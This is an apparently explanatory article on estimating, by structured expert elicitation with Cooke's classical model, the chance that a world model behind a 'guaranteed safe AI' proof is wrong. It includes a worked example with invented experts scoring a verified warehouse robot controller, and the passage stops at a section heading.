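# Structured expert elicitation of the probability that a world model is wrong

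## The probability that a safety proof leaves out

Structured expert elicitation means obtaining probabilities from experts by a fixed, documented procedure. Analysts use it when a decision depends on a probability and there are no data to estimate it from. In one version, Roger Cooke's classical model, the analyst scores the experts on questions with known answers and then gives more weight to those who did well.

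Structured expert elicitation has a new use in AI safety. Some researchers propose to prove mathematically that an AI system will obey a safety rule. The proof is about a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and it applies to the real world only as far as that description is accurate. Someone must therefore estimate the probability that the description is wrong, and expert judgment is one of the few ways to do so. It is not yet known whether experts can give an estimate they can defend.

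*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this family of proposals its name. Each proposal combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The specification states mathematically which effects people will accept. The verifier checks the AI system against the specification inside the model and issues a quantitative guarantee. In one of the paper's examples, a self-driving car, the specification is a partly ranked set of driving rules. The world model is a collection of scenarios that covers the car's other components, the people and vehicles around it and how they behave, the road layout, the time of day and the weather. Engineers would write some of this by hand and learn the rest from data. The verifier must show that the driving software keeps to the rules in those scenarios. Outside them, a backup system upholds a smaller core of rules on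 weaker assumptions.

In the formal definition, a world model m takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next and what the system observes. The specification ψ assigns a value between 0 and 1 to each pair of a policy π (the rule by which the system picks its actions) and a world model. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system passes if the result lies in a permitted range. This calculation does not take reality as an input, but there is a separate requirement that the world model should cover all the system's future effects that bear on the specification. No verifier can check that requirement, because a verifier has only the model.

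### A chance of error at every step

Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong and want the guarantee to reflect it. A footnote in their paper gives what they call a very simple example. Suppose the specification covers n steps of operation, and there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε (epsilon) per step. A policy that provably satisfies the specification in the model will then satisfy it in the real world with probability at least

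(1 − ε)^n.

Because of the exponent, long runs require a very small ε. With ε at one in a million and a run of a million steps, the formula gives about 37%. To reach 99% over the same run, ε has to be about one in a hundred million. A controller that acts ten times a second completes a million steps in only 28 hours.

The formula also requires ε to bound the chance of error at each step given no earlier error, a condition the footnote leaves unstated. This is because the chance of completing n steps without an error is the product of the chances of getting through each step when all the earlier ones went well. The steps need not be independent, but a bound on the unconditional chance of error at each step is not enough. Suppose that exactly one error is bound to occur in a million steps and is equally likely to fall on any of them. An expert who put the chance of error at one in a million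 for each step would be right, but the run would still be certain to contain an error. The chance of error given no earlier error rises with each step, reaching one half at the second-to-last step and certainty at the last. Parts that wear out and patient adversaries behave a little like this. An analyst who has only the unconditional chance per step can claim only that the chance of an error-free run is at least 1 − nε, which is zero in this example.

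Many modelling mistakes, by contrast, are made once, before the system starts running. For example, an engineer might leave black ice out of a car's road model. Let q be the probability that the model has a flaw of this kind from the start. If it has none, the proof holds for as long as the car runs, so the probability of safety is at least 1 − q, however many steps the run lasts.

The gap between the two bounds can be very wide. If q is 1% and a flaw, when present, causes an error at each step with probability one in ten thousand, the chance of an error at the first step is one in a million. That chance falls over time, because each step without an error is slight evidence that there is no flaw. One in a million is therefore a correct value for ε, and the formula in the footnote gives 0.37 for a million steps, while the actual probability of a run without error is 0.99.

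Most real systems probably face both problems. Dalrymple and colleagues advise designers to assume that conditions will shift, partly because powerful AI will itself create new situations, so a model that is sound at first may not remain sound. If an initially sound model fails with probability at most ε per step, the bound becomes (1 − q)(1 − ε)^n. Anyone questioning experts has to decide which of these quantities to ask about, because "How likely is the model to be wrong?" does not specify which.

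Dalrymple and colleagues give no source for ε. The obvious way to estimate it is to count failures, but the estimate would apply only to conditions like those of the trial. If those conditions held throughout, about 300 million steps without an error would support a claim, at 95% confidence, that ε is below one in a hundred million. At ten steps a second, that is a little under a year of driving, or four days for a fleet of a hundred cars. Dalrymple and colleagues reject testing as a sufficient basis for safety because conditions can change. In their example, a car drives a million miles without intervention, after which human drivers get used to it and start driving more aggressively around it.

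### What counts as a wrong model

Experts could reasonably interpret the question "What is the probability that this model is wrong?" in different ways. One might answer 100%, because every model of traffic is false in some detail. Another might consider how often observations contradict the model. If the model assumes that pedestrians move at no more than three metres a second, the sensors of a city fleet will record a violation every day. A third might estimate how often the model is wrong in a way that leads the car to break a safety rule, and arrive at a figure many orders of magnitude smaller.

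A violation of the model and a violation of the safety rule can each occur without the other. A jogger on the far pavement contradicts the model but is in no danger. The car may also hit a cyclist whom its sensors missed, with no observation contradicting the model until the impact. The formula therefore needs a different event, a world-model error, in which the real world does something relevant to safety that the model excludes or makes far too unlikely. Such an error removes the proof's protection but need not cause harm, which is one reason why (1 − ε)^n is only a lower bound.

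A world model can be wrong in detail and still support a valid safety proof if it uses what specialists in formal methods call sound overapproximation. The modeller replaces a precise prediction with a set of possibilities wide enough to contain whatever the real system will do, and the verifier must prove the policy safe for every member of the set. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for human beings, since an accurate and readable model of human behaviour looks out of reach. The world model for the car might let every pedestrian move in any direction at any speed up to 13 metres a second, which is faster than anyone has ever run. A car that is safe among all such pedestrians is also safe among real ones, even though the model describes them unrealistically. Formally, translating a real state into the abstract model and then running the model must yield every outcome that could come from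 running the real system first and then translating the result.

However, a very wide set can make a system too cautious to be useful. A car that must allow for a sprint into the road from every pavement can hardly pass a pedestrian at all. Engineers therefore have good reason to narrow the set, but each narrowing brings back some chance that reality falls outside it. Calling a set "wide enough" is also a claim about the world, and it can be wrong. A limit based on how fast people run, for example, may not cover a person thrown from a motorcycle. The difficulty remains even in the most ambitious version in Dalrymple and colleagues, a world model verified as a sound abstraction of the laws of physics. They point out that whether a molecule is toxic to people depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. With overapproximation, experts have a better question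 to answer, but they must still judge whether anything relevant to safety will fall outside the set.

### Doubt about the argument itself

The same gap exists wherever a scientific argument concludes that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, set it out as follows. Let X be the catastrophe and A the proposition that the argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has estimated P(X | A), the probability of X given A. A decision needs P(X), and

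P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

Suppose the argument looks solid but has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of the catastrophe is also one in a thousand. The second term is then one in a million, and the total is about a thousand times the figure in the report.

If A means "the world model is adequate" and a safety proof rules out X entirely within that model, the first term is zero and all of the risk is in the second. The bound 1 − q is the worst case, where P(X | not A) is 1. An analyst with grounds for a lower value can give a tighter bound, but must then elicit and defend a second number.

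Ord and colleagues divide A further into the adequacy of the theory, the adequacy of the model derived from it, and the correctness of the calculations. They call a theory or model adequate if it can predict the relevant features at the required precision, so Newtonian mechanics is adequate for many purposes although it is false. A computer-checked proof nearly eliminates the risk of miscalculation but does little to ensure that the theory and model are adequate. In one of their historical cases, the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8 because the designers at Los Alamos had left the contribution of lithium-7 out of their model, an omission that rechecking the arithmetic would not have revealed.

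Ord and colleagues' main example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, which some critics feared would create black holes able to consume the Earth. A safety analysis by Giddings and Mangano had found no significant risk, using several layers of argument. Such black holes should evaporate at once. If they did not, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and collisions in nature would already have exposed the danger. If they were both stable and neutral, the ones that cosmic rays produce would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues approved of this approach because a flaw in one argument would not undermine the others. They then calculated that, with 6.5 billion lives at stake and, purely for illustration, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths, the probability that the argument is flawed and disaster follows,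 P(X | not A) P(not A), must stay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if only one argument of this quality in 10,000 contained a serious error, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be under 0.15%, and they saw no argument for a value that low.

They also had a precedent in the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an earlier American accelerator that had run for five years on a safety argument with a gap in it. The argument relied partly on the Earth having survived so far, but any surviving observer would see that, even if such disasters were common. But when Tegmark and Bostrom closed the gap, they still put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the flaw in the argument had not meant that the collider was dangerous.

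Michelangelo Mangano of CERN objected to this reasoning when Ord presented it at an Oxford conference in July 2008. According to Ronald Bailey's article in Reason, *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, Mangano protested that he could apply a doubt of one in a thousand to everything, and Ord replied that the analysis should apply only to experiments that threaten the survival of humanity. The written version gives a fuller answer, using the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of a mechanism by which dropping a pencil could end the world, and not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the expected losses cancel.

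Mangano and Ord were to some extent estimating different things, because Ord's estimate includes the chance that the physics is wrong, which Mangano's leaves out. Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). Ord's overall estimate, which he gave to *Reason* magazine for a correction, was between one in 10,000 and one in a million.

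The pencil reply keeps the argument from ruling out everything. It does not really answer the other half of Mangano's complaint, that a figure of one in a thousand does not depend on the particular argument being examined. Ord and colleagues based the figure largely on the rate at which journals, mostly biomedical ones, retract papers, and they concede that they have very little basis for any value of P(X | not A). A flat rate of doubt would lower confidence in a careful world model and a careless one by the same amount. A regulator choosing between the two needs a separate figure for each, which is the best reason for asking people who have studied the model in question.

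### Whether an adequate model is possible

Some critics of guaranteed safe AI think it is premature because nobody can build an adequate world model for the dangers that matter most. In the formula, ε would be far too large to be useful. Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that the sciences lack both the rules and the measurements needed to turn the relevant parts of the world into such a system. He draws a comparison with the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars in 2021. Engineers verified that the lander's software would not fail through internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the descent itself or about a defective transistor in the computer. An analysis he cites attributes roughly a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so flawless verification would not reduce the other four fifths.

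Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, reaches a similar view from long experience with software testing. He says that a world model and a specification only move the problem, because someone must then convince him that the model matches the real world closely enough. He would rather people put the effort directly into working out what could go wrong and why, though he still wants formal methods used alongside other approaches.

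Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, replies that the critics ask for more precision than a guarantee requires. Dickson had said that predicting the harm from a new virus would require simulating an entire human body over years. Ammann answers that a guarantee against infection only requires comparing each protein of the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells, and rejecting the virus if any pair could let it in. This test overapproximates the danger, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. She says the approach suits fields where the science is solid and chaos does not dominate, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and she does not recommend it for chatbots. Martinez Suñe, also replying to Dickson, points out that the approach relies on a quantified bound and does not require a failure rate of zero.

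The virus example supports both sides. It shows how a modest model can replace one that would be impossible to build. It also shows where an error would come from. The guarantee covers one route to harm, but Dickson had already mentioned another, which is using gene-editing tools to insert a dangerous sequence directly into human DNA. Anyone assessing that world model would want to know how many such routes its builders had failed to list.

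Dalrymple and colleagues also make a bolder argument for feasibility. They reason that the most worrying AI systems are assumed to carry out complicated plans reliably, so a world in which such systems are possible must permit accurate models. This seems insufficient, because an AI system might predict its surroundings very well without giving human auditors a model they can read. Their more general reply, which Ammann repeats, is harder to dismiss. They argue that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that theirs at least makes them explicit. They also plan to monitor the system as it runs for signs that the model has failed. Neither side treats ε as zero, but they disagree about how small it can get and in which fields, and their exchange produced no value for any field.

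ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has meanwhile put public money into the idea through a programme named Safeguarded AI. In early 2024 the programme set out to demonstrate useful AI under mathematical guarantees and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had dropped a plan to fund specialised machine learning because general models were likely to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), his successor, Ammann, moves the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for modelling and proof, judges timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than before, and puts cybersecurity first.

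The same document bears directly on ε. As the search for proofs scales up, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to audit with care. The formula from Ord and colleagues shows why. Proofs that are easier to produce shrink P(X | A) and nearly eliminate errors of calculation, so a growing share of the remaining risk lies in the second term. The programme is paying for software to help people state their assumptions and search for hidden ones and for counterexamples. Such an audit can reveal an assumption that nobody had noticed, but someone still has to judge how likely that assumption is to fail.

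## Cooke's classical model applied to a verified robot controller

Roger Cooke and his colleagues at Delft University of Technology developed the classical model so that outsiders could check this kind of judgment. It is named after classical hypothesis testing because the analyst treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis and tests it against data. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, call its aim "rational consensus". The parties to a decision agree on the method before anyone knows the result, and a party that later rejects the result has to show what was wrong with the method. That would help in a dispute over ε, where the developer has an interest in a low number and critics have reason to distrust the developer's number.

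This example applies the real procedure to a warehouse robot, using invented experts and answers. Engineers have proved that the robot's controller will never drive it into a person as long as the surroundings behave as the world model allows. In that model, people on foot move at no more than three metres a second, the floor always gives the wheels a certain minimum grip, and the load on a pallet never shifts by more than ten centimetres. The operator wants to know how often the surroundings will break these limits once the robot is working among its staff.

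### Asking about something observable

Cooke's first rule is to ask experts only about quantities that someone could in principle observe. *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke and Goossens, 1999) defines uncertainty as what observation removes and distinguishes it from ambiguity, which only clearer wording can remove. The question "Is the model wrong?" is mostly ambiguous, because two experts who saw the same events could still answer it differently.

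The observation does not have to be practical to make. In *How to conduct a classical model study*, Colson (2016) tells analysts to look for hypothetical measurements and gives the example of a panel on breastfeeding and intelligence. The panel's target questions concerned the results of an ideal experiment in which researchers randomly assign very large numbers of infants to four feeding patterns and test them at age ten. Nobody will run that experiment, but it is clear what it would measure.

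For the robot, the analyst can ask, "In how many of the next 10,000 shifts will at least one sensor reading fall outside the predicted set?" A simple program could count these shifts. Each expert answers with three numbers, the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. An expert who answers 40, 60 and 110 thinks there is a 5% chance that the count will be 40 or lower, a 50% chance that it will be 60 or lower, and a 5% chance that it will exceed 110.

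The analyst still has to specify in the question which warehouses and kinds of shift it covers, and whether the operator may change the shelving or staff in the meantime. Experts often object that they need more information. The standard reply is that they should widen their ranges to allow for whatever the question leaves open. The panel can then account for changing conditions, which worry the designers of guaranteed safe AI, but only if the analyst makes clear in the question that conditions may change.

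The count also only approximates the number of world-model errors, because it includes harmless violations and omits whatever the sensors miss. The analyst could exclude most of the harmless violations by counting only readings from within the robot's braking distance, and could catch some of the missed errors by asking separately how often overhead cameras will show something outside the set. Both changes bring the question closer to the event that ε describes, but they also make the counted event rarer and harder to check.

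The rule also implies that experts should not have to put ranges on a model's internal parameters. Cooke and Goossens report that when analysts studied models of how radiation moves through soil, plants and animals, the institutes that had built them could not supply anyone able to quantify the uncertainty in the models' transfer coefficients. The experts could give uncertainties for measurable quantities that the models predict, and the analysts then worked backwards from these to the coefficients. The robot's designers would likewise do better to ask experts about stopping distances than about a friction parameter.

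Even when an outcome can be observed, there may be no one with the expertise to predict it. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, warn that experts may be unable to predict outcomes that depend heavily on behaviour, and people's behaviour around robots is a large part of this question. They also consider expert judgment unnecessary when there is enough data and people agree on how to use it. A hundred robots working three shifts a day would finish 10,000 shifts in about five weeks, so the panel is useful mainly before the robots arrive, or for sites that differ from those where they already work.

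### Choosing the seed questions

Alongside the target question, the analyst asks seed questions, whose answers the experts do not know but the analyst knows or soon will. Cooke and Goossens argue that any field with real expertise should have suitable seed questions, because it has theories and measurements that bear on the target. If the parties cannot find seed questions they accept as relevant, the analyst should aim for something weaker than rational consensus, such as a survey of opinion in the field.

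Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, classify seed questions by subject and by time. A question can come from the experts' own field or an adjacent one, and its answer can lie in the future or in existing records. They prefer predictions from the same field and treat questions about the past of an adjacent field as a last resort. The robot panel could use one of each kind:

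| Kind of seed | Possible question |
|---|---|
| Same field, future | In how many of the next 400 shifts at the pilot warehouse will a sensor record a person moving faster than the model allows? |
| Same field, past | In how many of the 2,000 shifts in last year's unpublished logs did the floor's grip fall below the model's minimum? |
| Adjacent field, future | In how many of the next 1,000 forklift shifts at the same sites will a human driver make an emergency stop? |
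| Adjacent field, past | In how many of 500 unpublished braking tests did a hospital delivery robot overrun the distance its model predicted? |

All four questions ask for a count out of a stated number, as the target question does. Hanea and Nane insist on this match because skill at one kind of task may not carry over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who did well at giving quantiles for single quantities tended to do worse at judging how quantities depend on one another. General-knowledge questions are not a good substitute, because Colson and Cooke report that experts answer them no better than other people do and that scores on them do not predict how well an expert will do within the field.

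A seed question can fail even when it comes from the experts' own field. In a study of space debris, the analysts asked how many tracked particles had entered orbit in each year from 1961 to 1986. The experts had no year-by-year knowledge and answered as if the number had grown steadily, but it had fluctuated. A question about the grip of one warehouse's floor in one March could fail in the same way.

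Another case in the same collection, a Dutch study of dikes, is closer to what the robot panel needs. Its seed questions concerned the ratio of predicted to measured water levels when the water stood about 2 metres above a baseline, and its target questions concerned the same ratio above 3.5 metres. The study therefore scored the experts on a model's error in moderately high water, then trusted them on its error in extreme water. The robot panel's experts would similarly be scored on ordinary violations and trusted on rare ones. Whether that is justified depends on transfer, the extent to which good performance on seed questions predicts good performance on target questions.

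The dike study also shows why the seeds should come from different places. It had 47 seeds, but many were repeated measurements from the same stations, so the analysts counted them as ten for comparisons with other studies. If every seed for the robot came from one warehouse in one month, a single unusual event, such as the arrival of untrained temporary staff, could make an expert miss on all of them.

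Practitioners disagree about how many seeds are enough. The 1999 guide gives 10 to 30 as typical, Colson advises at least ten, and Hanea and Nane want at least 15 for a workshop of a day or more with no more than 35 target questions. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) lists 49 studies, 23 of which used exactly ten. One of the 23, on mistakes by air traffic controllers, had five experts, and a similar study of flight crews had five experts and eight seeds. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites critics who consider ten too few. By one critical calculation, an analyst would need 1,546 judgments to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration.

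### Scoring two experts

A real panel would have perhaps five to ten members. The analyst would test the questions on another specialist, train the panel in giving quantiles, and then usually interview the members one at a time. Two experts, Ada and Ben, are enough to show the arithmetic. Each has answered ten seed questions.

An expert's three quantiles divide the possible answers to a question into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, the true answer falls into them with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). The analyst records the fractions s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄) that actually fall into each bin over N seeds, and measures the mismatch by

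I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

An empty bin contributes nothing to the sum. If the expert's probabilities are right and the seeds are independent, then for large N the quantity 2N·I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability that such a variable would be at least as large as the value observed:

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N·I(s, p)).

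For Ada, the four bins contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers. Her mismatch is 0.2 ln 2 + 0.8 ln(0.4/0.45), or 0.044, so 2N·I is 0.89 and her calibration score is 0.83. For Ben, the bins contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten true answers lie outside ranges he expected to contain nine. His mismatch is 0.6 ln 6 + 0.4 ln(0.2/0.45), or 0.75, so 2N·I is 15.0 and his score is 0.0018. If Ben's stated probabilities were right, a mismatch at least this large would occur about twice in a thousand panels.

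Ada's 0.83 is the highest possible score on ten seeds, because a perfect match would require half an answer in each outer bin. A perfect score requires at least 20 seeds. Differences among good scores mean little, but very low scores are more informative. Hanea and Nane construct a pair of experts who give identical answers except for four medians, which for one expert equal the true values. The bins count a true value equal to the median as below it, so that expert's answers fall 1, 6, 2, 1 and the score is 0.39 instead of 0.83. They add that the chi-squared distribution is a poor approximation with only ten seeds.

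Experts like Ben are common. Of the 516 people in the 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues found only 133 whose probabilities would pass a test at the conventional 5% level. In an earlier set of 33 studies, Colson and Cooke found that more than half of the experts scored below 0.005. All of them were established specialists. An analyst who used one qualified person's 95% quantile for ε would probably be relying on someone like Ben.

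Calibration alone would reward people for giving very wide ranges, so the classical model also scores information. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles, and the true answer if it is known, and extends it by 10% of its length at both ends. A broad background distribution g covers this range, usually a uniform one. If the answers differ by more than about four orders of magnitude, the analyst makes g uniform on a logarithmic scale. The expert's own density f spreads the probability of each bin across it in the same way that g does. The information score for one question is then

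I(f, g) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ),

where rᵢ is the share of the background distribution that lies in bin i. The expert's overall score is the average over the seed questions.

Suppose Ada answers the target question with 40, 60 and 110 shifts out of 10,000, and Ben answers with 10, 20 and 30. The interval from 10 to 110, extended by 10 at each end, runs from 0 to 120. Ada's bins cover 40, 20, 50 and 10 units, which gives her an information score of 0.36. Ben's cover 10, 10, 10 and 90, which gives him a score of 1.36. To keep the example short, assume that their averages over the ten seeds are the same.

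### From scores to a combined answer

The weight of expert e is the product of the two scores, subject to a cutoff α:

w(e) = C(e) × I(e) if C(e) ≥ α, and 0 otherwise.

Ada's weight is 0.83 × 0.36, or about 0.30. Without a cutoff, Ben's is 0.0018 × 1.36, or about 0.0024, so he would have less than 1% of the total weight. His ranges are far more informative than hers, but that does little to offset his low calibration score. According to the 1999 guide, in a panel of five experts with 20 seeds, calibration scores typically vary over four orders of magnitude, while information scores seldom differ by more than a factor of three.

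The analyst then combines the experts' densities into a weighted average,

f = Σ w(e) f(e) / Σ w(e),

and scores the result on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst repeats this for different values of α and keeps the one for which the combination has the highest product of calibration and information. Here the only choice is between Ada with a trace of Ben and Ada alone. Suppose that Ada alone scores higher. Equal weighting skips the scores and gives each expert half.

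| Distribution for the target question | 5% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 40 | 60 | 110 |
| Ben | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Equal weighting | 11 | 37 | 105 |
| Performance weighting (Ada alone) | 40 | 60 | 110 |

The equal-weighted median lies between the top of Ben's range and the bottom of Ada's, where neither expert expects the answer to be. The combined distribution gives less than a 1% chance that the count will be between 30 and 40. The two weighting schemes give almost the same upper quantiles, so an operator who plans for the 95% quantile would make the same decision under either. If two more experts agreed with Ben, the equal-weighted median would fall to 23, but the 95% quantile would fall only to about 98, and the decision would still be the same. For a safety decision, equal weighting keeps a lone pessimist's view in the upper tail until the optimists greatly outnumber her.

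Performance weighting can also give all the weight to one expert, as it does here with Ada and did in 15 of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens reviewed. They tell clients who object that an expert with zero weight is still valuable, because the others had already contributed that expert's knowledge and because the panel can show whether the result would hold without its best member. The second reason is weak here, because without Ada the panel's 95% quantile would be 30.

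Colson and Cooke describe a less extreme case, in which nine experts assessed the damage that invasive species have done in the Great Lakes. Their calibration scores on 13 seed questions ranged from 0.45 to about one in a billion. Only two experts received any weight, and their combination scored 0.93, compared with 0.044 when all nine were weighted equally. The two schemes gave similar medians, but the 90% ranges under equal weighting were on average 34% wider. Both schemes were scored on the same questions that set the weights, which favours performance weighting. A fair comparison would use questions that were not used to set the weights.

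The rule also has to discourage strategic answers, because an expert who wants influence might narrow a range or shift a median. Cooke showed that with the cutoff in place the weight is, over a large number of questions, a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that experts maximise their expected weight only by stating what they really believe. With only ten questions, this result is at best a reassurance. Single questions also affect the scores too much. Removing one of Ben's misses would raise his calibration score from 0.0018 to 0.0085, nearly a factor of five, which is why the guide tells analysts to repeat the calculation leaving out each seed question in turn.

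### What ten or twenty questions can test

Safety depends mostly on the upper tail, and few of the seeds provide any evidence about it. With ten seeds, an expert whose probabilities are right should expect one true answer to fall outside the 90% range. Colson and Cooke calculate that such an expert would have three or more outside it 7% of the time, so three misses would not justify rejection at the 5% level. Four misses would, because the expert would have four or more only about 1% of the time.

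The test is even weaker for the 95% quantile alone. Suppose true answers exceed an expert's 95% quantile one time in ten, twice as often as they should. With ten seeds, that expert has a 74% chance of at most one such miss, compared with 91% for an expert whose quantile is right, so most panels could not distinguish the two. Twenty seeds separate them better, with chances of 39% and 74%, but the two experts would still often look alike.

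The analyst can't rely on more extreme quantiles either, because studies use too few seed questions to check them. With ten seeds, a true answer should exceed a correct 99.9% quantile in only about one panel in a hundred. To confirm at 95% confidence that true answers exceed the quantile no more than one time in a thousand, the analyst would need about 3,000 seeds without a miss. The 49 recent studies used at most 48 seeds each.

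This matters because ε, the probability that a randomly chosen shift will contain a reading outside the set, is the mean of the distribution for the count divided by 10,000. For Ada the procedure gives a mean of 67.5, so ε is about 0.7% per shift. But she never stated a mean. She said only that there was a 5% chance of more than 110 such shifts, and the 10% overshoot rule then placed all of that probability between 110 and 120. Her three quantiles are consistent with any mean from 50.5 to 578.5. The mean would be 578.5 if she assigned the remaining 5% to every shift containing a violation.

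An expert should hold that belief if they think there is a 5% chance that the model has a basic flaw, for example that the new building's polished floor reflects the laser sensors' beams and produces impossible readings all day. The formula (1 − ε)^n gives about a 51% chance of a hundred shifts without a violation if ε is 0.7%, and less than 1% if ε is 5.8%. The standard questions and scores do not distinguish between these two cases. An analyst who needs ε should therefore ask about a basic flaw separately instead of letting the software fill in the tail.

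### Why one in a million is out of reach

An ε of 0.7% per shift is far too high for a safety guarantee, so the engineers would widen the predicted set and count only violations close to a moving robot. Suppose they come back with a model that they believe fails in one shift in a million. A trial could support that claim only if it were very long. If each shift independently has the same chance p of a failure, the probability of N shifts without one is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper limit on p is the value that makes this probability equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives N ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3, and for small p the left side is close to −Np. Hence

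p ≈ 3/N.

Ten thousand shifts without a failure are therefore still compatible with a failure rate of 3 in 10,000. Supporting a claimed rate of one in a million takes about three million shifts without a failure, which would take a hundred robots 27 years. If one failure occurs along the way, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million shifts. Evidence against the claim can come much sooner, because a single failure in the first thousand shifts would have a probability of only one in a thousand if the claim were true.

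The same arithmetic applies to the seed questions used in expert elicitation. To score an expert on rates near one in a million, the analyst needs questions whose true answers are known to be about that size, and establishing those answers takes millions of recorded trials. Such records may exist for mass-produced parts, but those are at best an adjacent field. The available seed questions about the robot's own surroundings will involve rates of perhaps one in ten to one in a thousand.

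The question format also fails when failures are very rare. An expert who is sure that the rate is one in a million expects 0.01 failures in 10,000 shifts and will answer 0 for all three quantiles. The classical model requires three different numbers, because it treats the answer as a continuous quantity. The analyst can instead ask for the rate in a very long run of similar shifts, which is observable in principle. But Hanea and Nane note that people estimating very small percentages tend to give zero as their 5% quantile, and that analysts then usually adjust the answer by a tiny amount such as 10⁻⁸. This is harmless in most studies, but if ε is itself around 10⁻⁸, the adjustment is as large as the quantity the panel was supposed to estimate.

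Dividing the rare failure into steps that are each fairly common saves time only if engineers can stage the earlier steps, for instance with dummies, and the staged cases resemble real ones. Suppose a person steps out from behind a rack in one shift in a hundred, the rack hides that person from the sensors in one such case in a hundred, and the person then moves faster than the model allows in one of those cases in a hundred. The product is one in a million, and about 300 trials would be enough to put an upper limit of 1% on each factor. But the last factor applies only after the first two events, which happen together in one shift in 10,000, so waiting for 300 natural cases would again take three million shifts. The approach also covers only the sequences of events that someone has thought of.

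A panel could still produce a figure of one in a million, with quantiles around it and a calibration score of 0.83 for Ada, the expert who supplied it. The score would be evidence that she gives accurate ranges for rates around one in a hundred. To rely on her figure, the operator would have to assume that her accuracy extends to rates ten thousand times smaller, and none of her seed questions could test that assumption.

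## How performance weighting has done on questions not used to set the weights

Nobody can test whether Ada's accuracy extends to failures that have never happened. But researchers can use about three decades of classical-model panels to test the easier question of whether experts who do well on some seed questions from their field also do well on the rest.

### The panels and their experts

Cooke and Goossens collected the data from 45 panels completed by 2006 in the Delft database, which holds about 67,000 probability distributions from 521 experts. Paying clients commissioned the studies, on subjects that included nuclear accidents, volcanoes, infected chickens and office rents, and reviewed each one before accepting it. The panels had 4 to 77 experts and 5 to 55 seed questions. The 33 studies that followed, from 2006 to March 2015, are more uniform, with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed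 questions.

Colson and Cooke found that fewer than a third of the experts in those 33 studies were statistically accurate. But according to the scores in their 2017 paper, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, the equal-weighted average of the experts' distributions would have passed a test at the 5% level in 32 of the 33. Overconfident experts often put their narrow ranges in different places, so the average is broader than most of the individual distributions and catches more of the true answers. Equal weighting did worse in the older panels, scoring 0.05 or lower in 7 of the 45.

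An analyst gets this benefit only by averaging the experts' distributions. Many people average the quantiles instead, which is easier. For Ada and Ben, that would give a 90% range of 25 to 70 shifts, compared with 11 to 105 from averaging the distributions. Colson and Cooke report that averaged quantiles failed the 5% test 18 times in the 33 studies.

### Scoring on the seeds that set the weights

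When analysts scored both combinations on all the seeds, performance weighting beat equal weighting in 32 of the 33 studies. Its combined score, the product of calibration and information, was on average 3.36 times as high (a geometric mean, like the other average ratios below). But as in the Great Lakes study, the same seeds were used to set the weights.

Testing performance weights on the seed questions used to set them can make the weights look better than they are. Suppose all five members of a panel are so overconfident that their 90% ranges contain only 60% of the true answers. Cooke (2013), in *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model*, calculates that such an expert has a 54% chance of failing, meaning a score below 0.05, on ten seed questions. If the five err independently, the chance that at least one of them passes is 1 − 0.54⁵, or about 95%. The analyst would give most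 of the weight to whoever passed, and the combination would look well calibrated on those ten questions. On ten new questions, the favoured expert would still have a 54% chance of failing.

It would be best to score the combination on the target questions, but clients usually commission a panel because those answers will not arrive in time. Researchers use cross-validation on the seeds instead. They set the weights on some of the seeds (the training set), score the combination on the others (the test set), repeat this for other ways of dividing the seeds, and average the results. With ten seeds and eight of them in the training set, there are 45 ways to divide them.

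Researchers have to balance the sizes of the two sets, because a small training set makes the weights close to arbitrary and a small test set makes the scores crude. With two test questions, a combination whose 90% ranges contain both true answers gets a calibration score of 0.94 if the answers fall on opposite sides of its medians and 0.36 if they fall on the same side, though a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see both results equally often. If only one answer falls inside its range, the score is 0.19.

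### Narrower ranges, less often right

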